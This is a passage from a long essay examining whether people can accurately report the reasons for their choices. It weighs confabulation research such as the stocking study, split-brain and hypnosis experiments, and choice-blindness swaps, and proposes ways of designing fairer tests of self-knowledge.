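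Sandis gives an example of reasons that fail this test. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt studied people who condemned harmless breaches of taboo and gave one reason after another. When the interviewer showed that a reason did not apply, they dropped it but rarely changed their judgement. One said that nothing could change their mind, though they couldn't explain why. Sandis concludes that these people held their view for no reason. Disgust caused it, but he doesn't think disgust was therefore their "real reason". He says much the same about a hypnotised person who follows an instruction and then explains why they did it. That person had no consideration to report because they hadn't acted on one.

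### Where the test fails

Suppose the flat was both close to work and cheap, and that either would have been enough for the woman to rent it.

| What she believes about the flat | Does she rent it? |
|---|---|
| Close and cheap | Yes |
| Close but not cheap | Yes |
| Cheap but not close | Yes |
| Neither | No |

She would still have rented it for the low rent if she had not believed it was close, and for the location if she had not believed it was cheap. The test therefore implies that neither belief was her reason. That can't be right, because she would not have rented it if she had held neither belief.

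Three explanations fit this table. She may have acted on both considerations, which philosophers call overdetermination. She may have acted only on the distance, although the rent would have persuaded her if the flat had been further away. Or she may have acted only on the rent, although the distance would have persuaded her if the rent had been higher. If she says "because it is close to work", she is at least partly right under the first two explanations and wrong under the third. A researcher who knows what she would have done in every row still can't tell which explanation is true.

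Asking instead whether distance alone would have been enough doesn't help, because the answer is yes in all three stories. A reason that she had but did not act on therefore also passes this version of the test.

The original test can also be wrong in the opposite way. Perhaps the thought of a short walk to work put the woman in such a good mood that she fell in love with the kitchen, and she rented the flat for the kitchen. She would not have rented it if she had thought it was far from work, but the distance influenced her only by improving her mood, much as the smell from the bakery made the passer-by hungry.

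Applying the test to a real choice is even harder because nobody can repeat the choice under the same conditions. If the researcher asks the woman what she would have done, her answer is just another self-report. Comparing groups gives averages, which may not be true of any individual. Observing many of her choices can give an attribute weight, a measure of how much distance generally matters to her, but she may have chosen this flat for another reason.

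Reasons held in reserve are a particular problem for Sandis because one hidden cause can supply several of them. Suppose an interviewer had told the shoppers before they chose that a laboratory had found all four pairs equally smooth, and they still preferred the pair on the right but now praised its weave. Perhaps position drew them to that pair whatever they thought of it, and they made up the praise afterwards. Or perhaps position makes a pair seem better in several ways, so they acted on the weave once smoothness was ruled out. A shopper in the original study who said "it was smoother" was probably confabulating if the first explanation is right, but she may have been telling the truth if the second is. Frank's case is similar, because if Arno had typed slowly, the bias might have made him seem more punctual.

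In a better experiment, the interviewer would convince the shoppers that the pairs were identical in every way. If they still chose the pair on the right just as often, then position can evidently affect choices without affecting beliefs about quality. Haidt's interviewer did something similar by questioning people until they ran out of reasons.

A researcher could also ask shoppers to rate the smoothness of each pair of stockings before they knew they would have to choose one. If the last pair got higher ratings, Sandis's explanation would become more likely. If all the pairs got the same ratings, and the chosen pair seemed smoother only after the choice, it would look as though people had added the smoothness later. Higher early ratings would not prove that anyone chose a pair because it was smoother, since position might have affected the ratings and the choice separately. But the ratings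 could still count for or against Sandis's explanation, so it is testable even though the original study didn't test it.

### The myth of one true motive

Critics of the shoppers often treat position and smoothness as competing explanations, so that evidence for one counts against the other. Hubacher Haerle calls the assumption behind this "the myth of the one true motive". He suspects people believe it partly because they picture causation as one billiard ball striking another. He also thinks they want each action to have a single motive so they can call it clearly good or clearly bad.

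If a choice can have several causes, there are at least three ways in which position could have influenced the shoppers:

- Position caused the choice, and the motive they gave played no part.
- Position and that motive both contributed to the choice.
- Position caused the motive, which then caused the choice.

The shoppers were wrong about their motive only in the first case. Sandis reads the study as an example of the third. Hubacher Haerle argues that we can't tell from the experiment which of the three happened, and that it therefore doesn't show that people fail to know their motives.

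He illustrates this with an example from Wilson. A customer in a fast-food restaurant usually orders a burger, but today she orders a chicken sandwich, explaining that it tastes good and is a little healthier. Earlier that day she passed an obese man, and without her realising it, this made her think about her own weight. Wilson says she is aware of part of the reason for her order. For Hubacher Haerle, knowing that part is enough for her to know her motive, because every explanation leaves something out and it would be absurd to expect her to list every cause of her choice.

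He is right that the stockings study can't rule out these readings, but it can't confirm them either. He puts the burden of proof on the sceptic because accepting the sceptic's view would mean giving up a great deal. We would have to accept, for example, that friends discussing why one of them became a philosopher and not a banker aren't really talking about what moved her. That justifies demanding good evidence for scepticism, but it doesn't show that people's explanations are accurate.

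His condition about luck applies here too. If a shopper would have said "it was smoother" whether or not smoothness had influenced her, she didn't know her motive, even if her answer happened to be true. The stockings study couldn't show whether shoppers knew their motives, because it didn't compare the answers of people influenced by smoothness with the answers of people who weren't.

### Why people give reasons and not causes

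If some shoppers had no reason for their choice, it is puzzling that they gave one instead of saying they didn't know. Keeling thinks people confabulate because they want to have met other people's demand for certain kinds of reasons. Someone who believes it will rain tomorrow ought to be able to say something like "the forecast said so". "I trust authority figures" might be true, but it isn't the kind of answer people expect. Similarly, if someone prefers an expensive branded yogurt, we expect to hear about its flavour. If she said that the advertising made it look like something sophisticated people eat, we would think something was wrong with her preference.

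This desire could mislead someone who doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A shopper might notice that sheerness would be a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings and take this as a sign that it was her reason. She might also overlook signs that it wasn't, such as having no memory of comparing how sheer the pairs were.

Keeling doubts the simpler explanation that people make up reasons to avoid looking foolish, because people also give reasons when they expect no audience. In a series of studies, Wilson and three colleagues had participants think about the reasons for their attitudes and told them that nobody would read what they wrote. Keeling says the participants still confabulated.

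Keeling also believes that people wrongly credit themselves with reasons more readily than they do others. In a 2007 study by Malle, Knobe and Nelson, people described a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained what each side had done. Other participants then explained the same behaviour from the description. The people in the conflict gave more reasons and fewer background causes than these outsiders, whether or not the outsiders knew the person whose behaviour they were explaining. The study supports her claim only indirectly, because it did not test whether the explanations were wrong. Keeling acknowledges that nobody has tested the claim directly.

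The 2007 study is also relevant to Sandis's complaint about the word "why". If the question is simply a request for reasons, it isn't surprising that shoppers didn't mention position. Keeling replies that both groups in the study presumably answered the same question but gave different kinds of answer. If so, the wording can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it.

If Keeling is right, people tend to offer a sensible reason whether or not they acted on one, so a sensible answer is weak evidence that they know why they acted. But it isn't evidence that they are wrong. A shopper who chose a pair of stockings for its smoothness and a shopper who just wanted to have a reason might give the same explanation. Keeling accepts that if Sandis is right about the stockings, her theory will apply to fewer cases than she had hoped.

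### What was introspection supposed to find?

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, December 2025) argues that sceptics draw the wrong conclusion from the stockings study because of two confusions. First, they look for the psychological causes of a decision process when they should look for the process itself. On this view, a shopper could introspect successfully by noticing how she compared the pairs and settled on one, even if she had no idea that their position had affected the comparison. Second, the article says, sceptics confuse introspecting on a decision with reasoning about it or remembering it.

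The second criticism has some merit, because the shoppers explained their choice only after making it. They may have been remembering the decision or working out a likely explanation rather than introspecting. If so, the study can't show whether introspection is accurate, though it still shows how people explain a choice when a stranger asks them about it a moment later.

The first criticism does not show that people who can observe their decisions also know the reasons for them. A shopper might accurately describe feeling each pair, noticing that one seemed smoother and then picking it up, without establishing that she picked it up *because* it seemed smoother. This is Davidson's distinction again. Even a perfect description of the process would not establish her reason unless she could observe the "because" itself.

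Sandis rejects the idea that people find their reasons by looking inward. He thinks the shopper's reason is a supposed fact about the stockings, not something in her mind, and that she knows it because she herself weighed the considerations and decided. He concludes that mistakes about one's own reasons are not failures of introspection. Even so, "I chose it because it was smoother" is a claim about why she acted, and it can be false. Researchers can test whether such claims are accurate without first settling how people know their reasons.

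### What to decide before scoring an answer

A researcher first has to decide what to ask. "Why did you rent this flat?" and "Why did you rent this flat and not the other one?" can have different answers. If both flats were close to the office, the short walk might explain why the woman was happy to rent the second flat, but not why she preferred it to the first. The stockings study has the same ambiguity, because a shopper who mentions sheerness might be explaining why she likes the pair, not why she prefers it to the others.

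The researcher also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. The table shows how the answer "it was smoother" could be scored, depending on the question and on what happened.

| Question | The pair seemed smoother, and she chose it for that | She thought of smoothness only after choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Which consideration did you act on? | Right | Wrong |
| What were all the influences on your choice? | Incomplete | Wrong |
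| How does this pair differ from the others? | Wrong | Wrong |

Even when a question clearly asks for "motives", researchers can disagree about whether the answer is correct. Hubacher Haerle borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone signs a petition and says that admiration for its promoter was one of the main influences, but that it is no ground for signing. Hubacher Haerle would count admiration as a motive, so on that view the report is correct if admiration did influence the signer. A researcher using Sandis's definition would probably mark the report wrong as a statement of the signer's reason, because the signer did not treat the admiration as a consideration in favour of signing.

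Finally, the researcher has to decide whether a partial answer is correct. Keeling notes that Nisbett later allowed, in a 1980 book with Lee Ross, that the shoppers might really have had the reasons they gave, though he and Ross still called the shoppers' causal analysis "inadequate or incomplete". Hubacher Haerle considers whether knowing one's motives requires identifying a *relevant* cause of one's action, and not just any cause, but isn't convinced that it does. He admits that such a requirement would help the sceptic, because position predicts people's choices much better than the motives they mention.

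The scoring rule can greatly change how many people count as right about their reasons. Suppose 100 people each choose a flat based on both the rent and the distance from work, with rent mattering more. When asked why they chose it, 60 mention only the distance, 30 mention only the rent, and 10 mention both. If any consideration that played a part counts as correct, all 100 are right. If they must mention the most important one, 40 are right, and if they must mention both, 10 are right.

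The most generous rule also makes guessing easiest. Rent and distance matter to most people looking for a flat, so a stranger who named either would nearly always be right too. A researcher who accepts partial answers from participants therefore has to accept them from the observers they are compared with, and has to choose the rule before seeing anyone's answers.

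## Can an experimenter give a person a reason and then ask for it back?

In the classic studies, researchers found causes that people didn't mention, but could not tell whether those people had acted on the reasons they reported. An experimenter could instead try to give someone a reason to act. If he acts for that reason, she can ask him why he acted and compare his answer with the reason she gave him.

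The test is fair only if the experimenter knows, without taking the person's word for it, that he acted on the reason she gave him, and if he can't get the answer right by memory or guesswork. Each of the familiar ways experimenters get people to do things fails at least one of these conditions.

### Reasons that a bystander could name

The simplest way to give someone a reason is to give them an instruction. The experimenter might tell the man to press the left button when a shape is red and the right button when it is blue. She varies the size and position of the shapes so that only their colour can guide him. After he makes a hundred presses without a mistake, she has excellent evidence that he is going by colour. When she asks why he just pressed the left button, he correctly answers "because it was red".

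However, he could give that answer by remembering the instruction and assuming that he had followed it. Anyone who overheard the instruction could give the same answer. The stockbroker presents the same difficulty, because he may only be reciting his training when he says how he judges a stock.

A payment is a more ordinary kind of reason. Suppose a researcher asks 100 people to spend a Saturday stuffing envelopes, and 4 agree. He offers another 100 people £300 each, and 96 agree. The calculation used for Maier's cords implies that at least 92 of those 96 would have refused without the money. But anyone who had heard about the offer could say why they agreed.

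The researcher could make the reason harder to guess by offering less money. If £5 raises the number who agree from 4 to 12, an outsider might well wonder whether a particular volunteer came for the money or for the company. But the researcher wouldn't know either, because he can be sure only that at least 8 of the 12 would have stayed at home without the £5, and he can't tell which ones.

The more reliably a consideration influences people, the more confident a researcher can be that it influenced a particular person, and the easier it is for everyone else to say that it did.

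### Influences that bypass deliberation

An experimenter can make the reason hard to guess by using an influence that nobody would expect. One such influence is a prime, which is a word, image or event that changes what a person does next without the person connecting the two. The word pairs in the 1977 study were primes.

A prime of this sort is hard to guess, but it isn't a consideration. Seeing "ocean" next to "moon" on a list is no reason to name Tide, and nobody treated it as one. Sandis makes the same point about someone who finds a dime in a phone booth and then helps a passer-by with directions. Finding the dime may help explain the kindness, but he thinks it misleading to call it the person's "real reason".

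A more basic problem with priming studies is that the prime may have no effect. In that case there is no influence for anyone to overlook, and a researcher who believes in the effect will mark true explanations as false. Psychologists have argued for years about which priming effects are real. In the British Psychological Society interview *'I am certain psychology will see many more train wrecks'*, the writer of a recent book on priming describes work by John Bargh, one of the best-known researchers in the field, as problematic. Most of the doubt concerns primes that supposedly change complicated social behaviour. It is easier to believe that one word can bring a related word to mind, but the word-pair study was small.

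Direct stimulation of the brain would leave less doubt about the cause. Suppose a researcher stimulates a woman's brain and her left hand goes up. If the current just moved her hand, she did not act. If it gave her a sudden urge to raise her hand, she may have acted, but she did not treat the current as a reason to raise it. When she says she was stretching, the researcher knows that she has left out the cause, but does not know of a reason she had that could be compared with her answer.

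Hypnosis is more complicated, because a hypnotist can suggest a belief. The Brains Blog's *Confabulatory explanations* describes experiments by Rahmanovic, Barnier and Cox, which imitated a delusion in which patients think one of their limbs belongs to someone else. The hypnotist told people who respond strongly to hypnosis that their non-dominant arm was somebody else's, and that they would forget the suggestion. The researchers then asked them to pick up objects from a tray next to that arm. When participants reached across with the other arm and were asked why, they said the nearer arm was tired or felt heavy.

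The researchers knew what the hypnotist had suggested, and an onlooker could hardly have guessed it, but they could not tell from this how the suggestion had worked. It may have stopped participants from using the arm without giving them any reason not to. It may have made the arm feel heavy, just as Professor Moody's bad mood could make an essay seem pedestrian, and then "it felt heavy" would correctly report the reason. Or participants may have left the arm alone because they believed it wasn't theirs. Only in this last case did the hypnotist plant a reason that participants failed to report. To find out which explanation is right, the researchers would have to ask participants how the arm felt and whose they thought it was, and so would be relying on their reports again.

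The instruction to forget also makes this a poor test of what people can do in good conditions. The Brains Blog calls this sort of ignorance "faultless", because nobody can introspect a suggestion they have successfully forgotten.

### One brain, two pictures

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If one of these split-brain patients looks straight ahead, a picture shown on their left reaches only the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand and usually can't produce speech.

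In the best-known experiment, the psychologist Michael Gazzaniga showed such a patient a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* explains that both halves of the brain could see the cards the patient then had to choose from. The left hand pointed to a shovel, to go with the snow, and the right hand pointed to a chicken, to go with the claw.

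When Gazzaniga asked about these choices, the patient immediately replied that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed", according to Gazzaniga's account, hosted online by The Planetary Society.

Gazzaniga knew why the left hand had pointed to the shovel, and the patient's explanation was wrong. But the half of the brain that produced the explanation had never received the snow scene. Perhaps the other half chose the shovel *because* shovels go with snow. If so, something in the patient did act on a consideration, but Gazzaniga asked the wrong half to explain the choice. A visitor who had seen both pictures would have given a better answer. The experiment is good evidence that people can produce a sensible explanation without knowing the real one, but it can't show whether someone who has the relevant consideration in mind can tell that she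 acted on it.

### Reasons that people reach on their own

A woman might think over two flats on her way home and choose one because it is close to work. The test is meant to study this sort of reason, but no experimenter gave it to her and she was alone when she chose, so a researcher has little evidence of it except her word.

Brain recordings might help an experimenter learn what a person chose without asking them. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*, showed 30 people a moving face and a rotating spiral, one on top of the other. For the first 30 trials, the researchers told each person which of the two to attend to. A computer used these trials to learn how the electrical activity on the person's scalp differed between the two cases. It could then identify the attended picture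 correctly 78.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After that, people chose for themselves which picture to attend to, and the computer inferred their choice from the recordings.

In principle, a researcher could try the same thing with reasons. She could tell some people to pick a flat for its location and others to pick one for its rent, train a computer to tell the two groups apart, and then use it on people who were choosing freely. But Rebouillat and colleagues' computer identified what people were attending to, not why they had chosen to attend to it. Even if a computer showed that the woman was thinking about distance as she signed the lease, that would not establish that distance was her reason for signing, and neither would a perfect transcript of her thoughts.

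The table compares these methods.

| What the experimenter does | Does the person act on it as a reason? | Can the experimenter establish this without asking? | Is the answer hard to guess or remember? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a rule to follow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Offers a large payment | Yes | Almost always | No |
| Uses a prime | No | Only its effect, and only across a group | Yes |
| Gives a hypnotic suggestion to forget | Perhaps | Only the suggestion itself | Yes |
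| Stimulates the brain | No | Only the cause | Yes |
| Shows a picture to one half of a split brain | The speaking half doesn't | Only the cause | Yes |
| Lets the person deliberate alone | Yes | No | Sometimes |

### Do people always interpret themselves?

Some philosophers have drawn a much broader conclusion from split-brain patients, hypnosis and the classic experiments. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people learn about their own beliefs, desires and decisions by interpreting themselves with the same abilities they use to understand others, so quickly that they don't notice doing it. He accepts that people can introspect what they perceive and imagine, but denies that they can introspect their attitudes. If he is right, people can't introspect their reasons either, because knowing one's reason for a decision requires knowing about one's attitudes.

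At its strongest, his argument from confabulation goes as follows:

1. People who confabulate are interpreting themselves, though it seems to them that they are introspecting.
2. So the sense of knowing one's own mind directly is not evidence of introspection, because people have it even when they are only interpreting.
3. Everyone needs an ability to interpret minds anyway, to deal with other people.
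4. This ability can explain both accurate and inaccurate reports about oneself, and there is no other good evidence for a separate ability to introspect attitudes.
5. The best explanation is therefore that people always interpret themselves.

Carruthers can answer the objection that people sometimes explain their own choices better than outsiders can. On his view, someone interpreting herself has much more evidence than a stranger has, including the images in her head and the way things feel to her, so she could do better without introspecting her reasons.

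He also explains why self-knowledge seems direct. According to *Awareness of Unawareness* (Kozuch and Nichols, 2011), he thinks evolution gave people the belief that their minds are transparent to them, because a mind-reading system without that belief would be far more complicated and no more accurate. He suggested testing whether people everywhere hold this belief by asking them whether Mary could be deciding to fetch water from the well without knowing it. In unpublished pilot work, Shuar people in the Ecuadorian Amazon thought this was impossible, although they thought someone else could easily fail to know what Mary was deciding. In five experiments of their own, Kozuch and Nichols found that people overestimated their access to their own minds, especially to their decisions, but did not assume they could introspect everything.

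Still, showing that people sometimes interpret themselves does not show that they always do. Some forged banknotes look just like real ones, but that doesn't mean every banknote is forged. Carruthers would reply that we have independent evidence that real banknotes exist, but none that introspection does. This reply relies heavily on his claim that confabulating and introspecting seem the same to the person doing them.

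In *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, Fiala and Nichols (2009) object that nobody had asked the participants in these studies whether they thought they were introspecting or interpreting. They also doubt that confabulation usually feels like introspection, because many confabulators don't sound sure. The typical answer in the study with the pill and the electric shocks began, "Gee, I don't really know". In another shock experiment, a typical explanation was "I guess maybe you turned the shock down". The psychologist Thalia Wheatley told them that when she asks people why they followed a hypnotic suggestion, they usually begin by saying they don't know, though many go on to confabulate.

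Their last example is Joe, a split-brain patient. Gazzaniga showed a saw to the right half of Joe's brain and a hammer to the left half, then asked him to draw with his left hand what he had seen. Joe drew a saw but said he had seen a hammer. When Gazzaniga asked why he had drawn the saw, Joe said he didn't know.

Fiala and Nichols conclude that confabulation and apparent introspection may well come from different mechanisms, because people usually report their current thoughts quickly and confidently. They admit that their examples are anecdotes and that, even if people have low confidence when they confabulate, this would not prove that introspection exists.

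The anecdotes are weak evidence, and some point the other way. Joe admitted that he didn't know, so his answer was not a confabulation. Other split-brain patients seem not to have hesitated. The patient with the shovel answered immediately. Discover's *The last of the split brain patients* describes another, who drew a smiling face after Gazzaniga had shown "smile" to the right half of his brain and "face" to the left. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient replied, "What do you want, a sad face?"

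Rebouillat and colleagues measured confidence more systematically. On a quarter of the trials in which people chose freely between the face and the spiral, the researchers had the computer display the picture that, by its estimate, people had *not* attended to. People then reported which picture they had attended to and how sure they were. Those who went along with the false feedback were more confident than those who contradicted it, although the researchers had warned everyone that the feedback could be deceptive.

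That seems to count against Fiala and Nichols, but the scoring leaves some doubt. If the computer was also correct on 78% of free choices, it was wrong on roughly 22%. On those trials the "deceptive" feedback was true, so a person who confidently agreed with it would be right but would count as a confident confabulator. The supposed confabulations were also most prominent when the recorded evidence was weak and variable, which is probably when the computer made most of its mistakes. So some of these confident errors may have been correct answers. In any case, the researchers asked people what they had chosen, not why. They also asked how sure people were, not whether they felt they were introspecting, and a person can be very sure of something she has inferred.

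Carruthers may be right, but the evidence from confabulation doesn't settle whether he is. Better evidence would come from a case where someone correctly reports her real reason even though interpreting herself would have led her to a different answer.

### Is such a case impossible?

If a researcher can establish a person's reason without asking him, other outsiders with the same evidence can too. A fair test would therefore be impossible if it required a reason that *nobody* could work out from outside.

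A fair test only requires that the person could not have worked out his reason from outside evidence. The researcher can have evidence that he lacks, such as the choices of hundreds of other people or a recording of his brain activity. So it is logically possible for her to know his reason from evidence he could not have used.

A serious practical difficulty remains, which is that an experimenter can't simply hide a reason from a person as she can hide a prime. To act on a consideration, he must be aware of it in some way and see it as favouring what he does. If he later forgets it, he has nothing to report. If he remembers it, he can make a good guess that it was his reason, because he knows that it was on his mind and that it is the sort of thing that moves people.

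Kozuch and Nichols list four ways in which someone might be thought to know the reason for a decision:

- She perceives one thought causing the decision, as she might see one billiard ball move another.
- She knows which reason it was because she chose to act on it.
- She introspects her thoughts and then infers which of them caused the decision.
- She infers everything, including what she was thinking.

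They suggest that Nisbett and Wilson probably hold the third view, and that Carruthers holds the fourth. On all four views, a person who acted on the only plausible consideration she had in mind would give the right answer. To tell the views apart, a researcher needs to find people who had a plausible consideration in mind but did *not* act on it, and check whether they cite it as their reason.

### A private fact about a job candidate

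An experimenter can try this by giving each person a private fact. Suppose people read applications from Clare and Dina, who both want to manage a bookshop. A computer then shows each participant one more fact in Clare's favour, drawn at random from a long list. One participant learns that Clare speaks Portuguese, and another that she used to keep a shop's accounts. A comparison group gets no extra fact. Everyone chooses a candidate and says which considerations they acted on. Observers see the applications and each participant's choice, but not the extra fact, and try to name the same considerations.

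This has several advantages over the methods in the table. Clare's ability to keep accounts is a real reason to hire her. Observers can't easily guess which fact the computer picked. Because the computer picks at random, participants can't identify the fact from what they already know about themselves either. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* leaves open the possibility that participants in its own experiments relied on such knowledge.

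But participants could beat these observers merely by remembering the fact they had read, so the observers need to see it too. Then the observers can make the same guess as the participant, and the researcher faces the same problem as with payments.

The other difficulty is that participants may have had enough reason to choose Clare without the extra fact. Suppose 50 of every 100 people choose her without it and 80 do with it. Then the fact changed the choice of at least 30 of those 80, but perhaps no more. If 45 of the 80 say they acted on the fact, they could all be right, provided they include the 30 whose minds it changed and 15 others who acted on it but would have chosen Clare anyway. They could also all be wrong, if all 45 would have chosen Clare anyway and the fact played no part in their choice.

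A stronger fact would remove most of this uncertainty. Suppose Dina has much the better application, but participants learn that her last employer fired her for stealing. If this raises the number who choose Clare from 5 in 100 to 95 in 100, at least 90 of those 95 chose Clare because of the theft. A participant who always cited the theft, without looking into her own mind, would be right about 95% of the time, and so would an observer who knew about the theft.

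A better approach is to compare facts that sound equally relevant but have different effects. Suppose learning about the accounts raises Clare's support by 30 percentage points and learning about her Portuguese has no effect, but observers who see these facts expect them to matter equally. If participants cite the accounts much more often than the Portuguese while observers cite both equally often, the participants' answers contain information that the facts alone don't provide. That would be better evidence than anything in the 1977 studies, but it would still be about groups, not individuals.

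Even this result would not prove that participants introspected their reasons. They might remember feeling more interested when they read about the accounts and infer that this was what persuaded them. Carruthers could accept that explanation. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, which discusses how to test whether training improves introspection, says that inference is difficult to rule out completely. It suggests training people's attention in a way unrelated to the process they will later report, such as through a course in mindfulness meditation. If the course made participants better at saying which facts had moved them, the improvement would be hard to attribute to learning more about hiring.

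The wording of the question matters here too. *Stranger than Fiction* describes an imaginary shopper, Swati, who praises the brightness of her chosen stockings only because she thinks the researcher wants her to justify her choice. In the bookshop experiment, someone like Swati would cite the strongest point in Clare's favour whether or not she had acted on it. The researcher could reduce this problem by telling participants that some of them had received facts that made no difference, and that "it made no difference" was an acceptable answer.

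The closest experiment may be in a preprint by Carlson (2023), which reports two experiments that changed how much people cared about others and then had them report their motives. Their reports changed accurately along with their preferences. Across all the experiments in the preprint, people's reports also agreed strongly with the preferences revealed by their choices, and were more accurate than observers' inferences. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. These results suggest that people can track changes in their motives. However, the reports concerned general motives, and someone can know that she has become more generous without knowing why she made a particular gift. She could also have learned of the change by noticing that she was giving more.

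It is much easier to show that something was *not* a person's reason. Suppose a participant makes a final choice, and the computer reveals only afterwards that Clare speaks Portuguese. If the participant says she chose Clare for her Portuguese, and nothing earlier had led her to think that Clare spoke it, the researcher knows that this was not her reason, whatever her real reason was.

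## What does secretly swapping a person's choice reveal?

In an experiment at Lund University in Sweden, researchers secretly handed people the option they had just turned down and asked why they had picked it. As with Clare's Portuguese, people learned some facts too late to have acted on them. Many didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they had never made. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

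### Two photographs and a hidden card

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair they found more attractive. On a swapped trial, the trick worked like this:

1. The experimenter holds up two photographs. Behind each one is a hidden copy of the other.
2. The participant points to the woman he prefers.
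3. The experimenter lowers both photographs face down and slides the hidden card towards him. It shows the woman he rejected. The experimenter's sleeve covers the photograph he chose.
4. The participant picks up the card, and the experimenter asks why he chose her.

The face was out of sight for about two seconds. Each participant judged 15 pairs. The researchers swapped three of the choices and asked for reasons on those three and on three ordinary trials. They dropped two people who saw how the trick worked when the experimenter fumbled it, which left 354 swapped trials.

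Participants showed signs of noticing during the experiment on 46 of these trials, or 13%. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed pick out the suspect photographs. They counted a swap as possibly detected even if the person also picked out unswapped photographs. Including these cases raised the total to 26%.

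Someone who catches one swap will probably start watching for others, so the researchers also calculated the rates without trials after a person's first detection. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues later repeated the experiment, and their paper, *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (2013), gives the corrected figures.

| | All swapped trials | Leaving out trials after a first detection |
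|---|---|---|
| Noticed at the time | 13% | 8.2% |
| Noticed at the time or afterwards | 26% | 20.4% |

The correction can make the detection rate too low. Suppose 2 people in 10 notice every swap and the other 8 never notice any, so the real rate is 20%. The 2 who notice contribute only one trial each, because their later trials don't count, while the 8 who don't contribute three each. The corrected rate is then 2 out of 26, or about 8%. The true rate for unsuspecting people is probably somewhere between the two columns.

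People missed the swap about as often when the two women looked very different as when they looked alike. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then they immediately noticed no more than 27%. Eye-tracking in an earlier version of the experiment confirmed that participants looked at the pictures both before choosing and while explaining, so they didn't miss the swaps simply because they failed to look. Of the people in the main experiment who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted a swap if there had been one.

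### What a swap can prove

Suppose a man picks a photograph of a blonde woman, is secretly handed one of a dark-haired woman instead, and says he chose her for her dark hair. The woman he chose was blonde, so dark hair was almost certainly not his reason, though the swap doesn't reveal what his reason was.

I say "almost" because he could have mistaken the colour of the first woman's hair. That is unlikely, but if he had praised the second woman's kind eyes instead, the researcher couldn't rule out that he had found the first woman's eyes kind too. To guard against this, Johansson and colleagues counted a report as a definite confabulation only if three raters all agreed that it mentioned something distinctive about the wrong face.

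Other reports mentioned something that only the original face had. For example, a participant might say he chose a woman because she was smiling, while holding a photograph of a woman who looks solemn. The researchers call this "an unquestionable case of truthful report", which is too strong. The participant evidently remembers that the first woman was smiling, but he may have chosen her for her hair, just as someone may know that hoovering will annoy the neighbour and do it for another reason.

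| What the participant mentions | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|
| A feature that only the rejected woman has | It was not his reason, unless he misperceived the woman he chose |
| A feature that only the chosen woman has | It may have been his reason |
| A feature that both women have | It may be why he liked her, but doesn't explain why he preferred her |
| Something vague, such as "a nice face" | Nothing |

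A stated reason is therefore easier to refute than to confirm. The feature he cites can't be why he chose the woman if she plainly lacked it, but if she had it, he might still have chosen her for something else about her.

The method can't refute a participant's stated reason on an ordinary trial, because he is holding the photograph he really chose, and any visible feature he reads off it will be one that the chosen woman has. He could invent his whole reason without saying anything a researcher could identify as false.

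A person who misses the swap hasn't necessarily made up a reason. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, holds that researchers can be confident such explanations are confabulations, because people are explaining a choice they didn't make. But a man who chose the first woman for her kind eyes may remember this and give his real reason when asked about the second, even though he is wrong about which woman he chose.

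Something like this may have happened in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, in which 100 people made financial choices and noticed at most 37.2% of the swaps. When people missed a swap, 62% of their responses still fit their original preference and only 20% implied that it had changed. An explanation that fits the original preference could still be a confabulation, but the missed swap doesn't prove that it is.

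It also matters that the experimenter has misled the participant. The card in his hand is strong evidence that he chose this woman, and the question "Why did you choose her?" presupposes that he did. Mouratidou, in *Choice awareness and manipulation blindness*, proposes the name "manipulation blindness" instead, because people miss the switch but may have been well aware of their choice when they made it. I think that is a fair point about the name. It doesn't change the more interesting result that people can sincerely give a reason that was never theirs, seconds after choosing, without realising that anything is wrong.

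### Do people make up their ordinary explanations too?

In the 2005 experiment, raters who didn't know which reports came from swapped trials found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. One might expect people who were inventing reasons to hesitate more, give less detail or sound less sure. People were also no more likely to say they had no reason after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often, but in only 5% of reports from swapped trials.

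In 2006 Johansson et al. looked more closely at people's explanations, using a new experiment with 80 people. After removing the swaps that people had noticed and some unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of ordinary choices and 163 of swapped ones. In about half of these, the experimenter had nodded and prompted people to keep talking for up to a minute, in case confabulation became more obvious when people spoke for longer.

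The researchers first compared the reports on more than 30 measures, such as how often people hedged, paused, laughed, referred to themselves or used the past tense. Only two measures differed, and only in the longer reports. People used slightly more nouns (8.9% of words, against 7.8%) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7%, against 3.7%) when explaining a choice they had really made than when explaining a swapped one. With that many measures, we would expect one or two to differ by luck. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 reports, and neither was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

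They then tried latent semantic analysis, a statistical measure of similarity in meaning, which assumes that words that often occur near each other are related. A program used a million words of Swedish to give each common word a position in an abstract space, with related words close together. The researchers averaged the positions of the words in each explanation to get a single point. They measured how far apart the ordinary and swapped explanations were on average, and compared this with the distance after shuffling the explanations at random. They describe the results as very similar to those of the other two methods.

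Replying to a commentary on the 2006 paper, the Lund researchers wrote that people may sometimes confabulate when they introspect about some decisions, and that the method itself doesn't settle whether they do so about others. They would have preferred to find clear differences between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices, because these might have helped them recognise truthful reports. Petitmengin and colleagues attribute a stronger conclusion to them, that people make up their ordinary explanations as well.

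The conclusion doesn't follow, because two people can say the same thing for different reasons. Someone who ate a restaurant's fish and someone who only read a review of it may both say it was fresh and the sauce was good. People describing a face in 20 words, the average length of the shorter reports, are likely to mention the eyes, the hair or the smile no matter where their explanation comes from.

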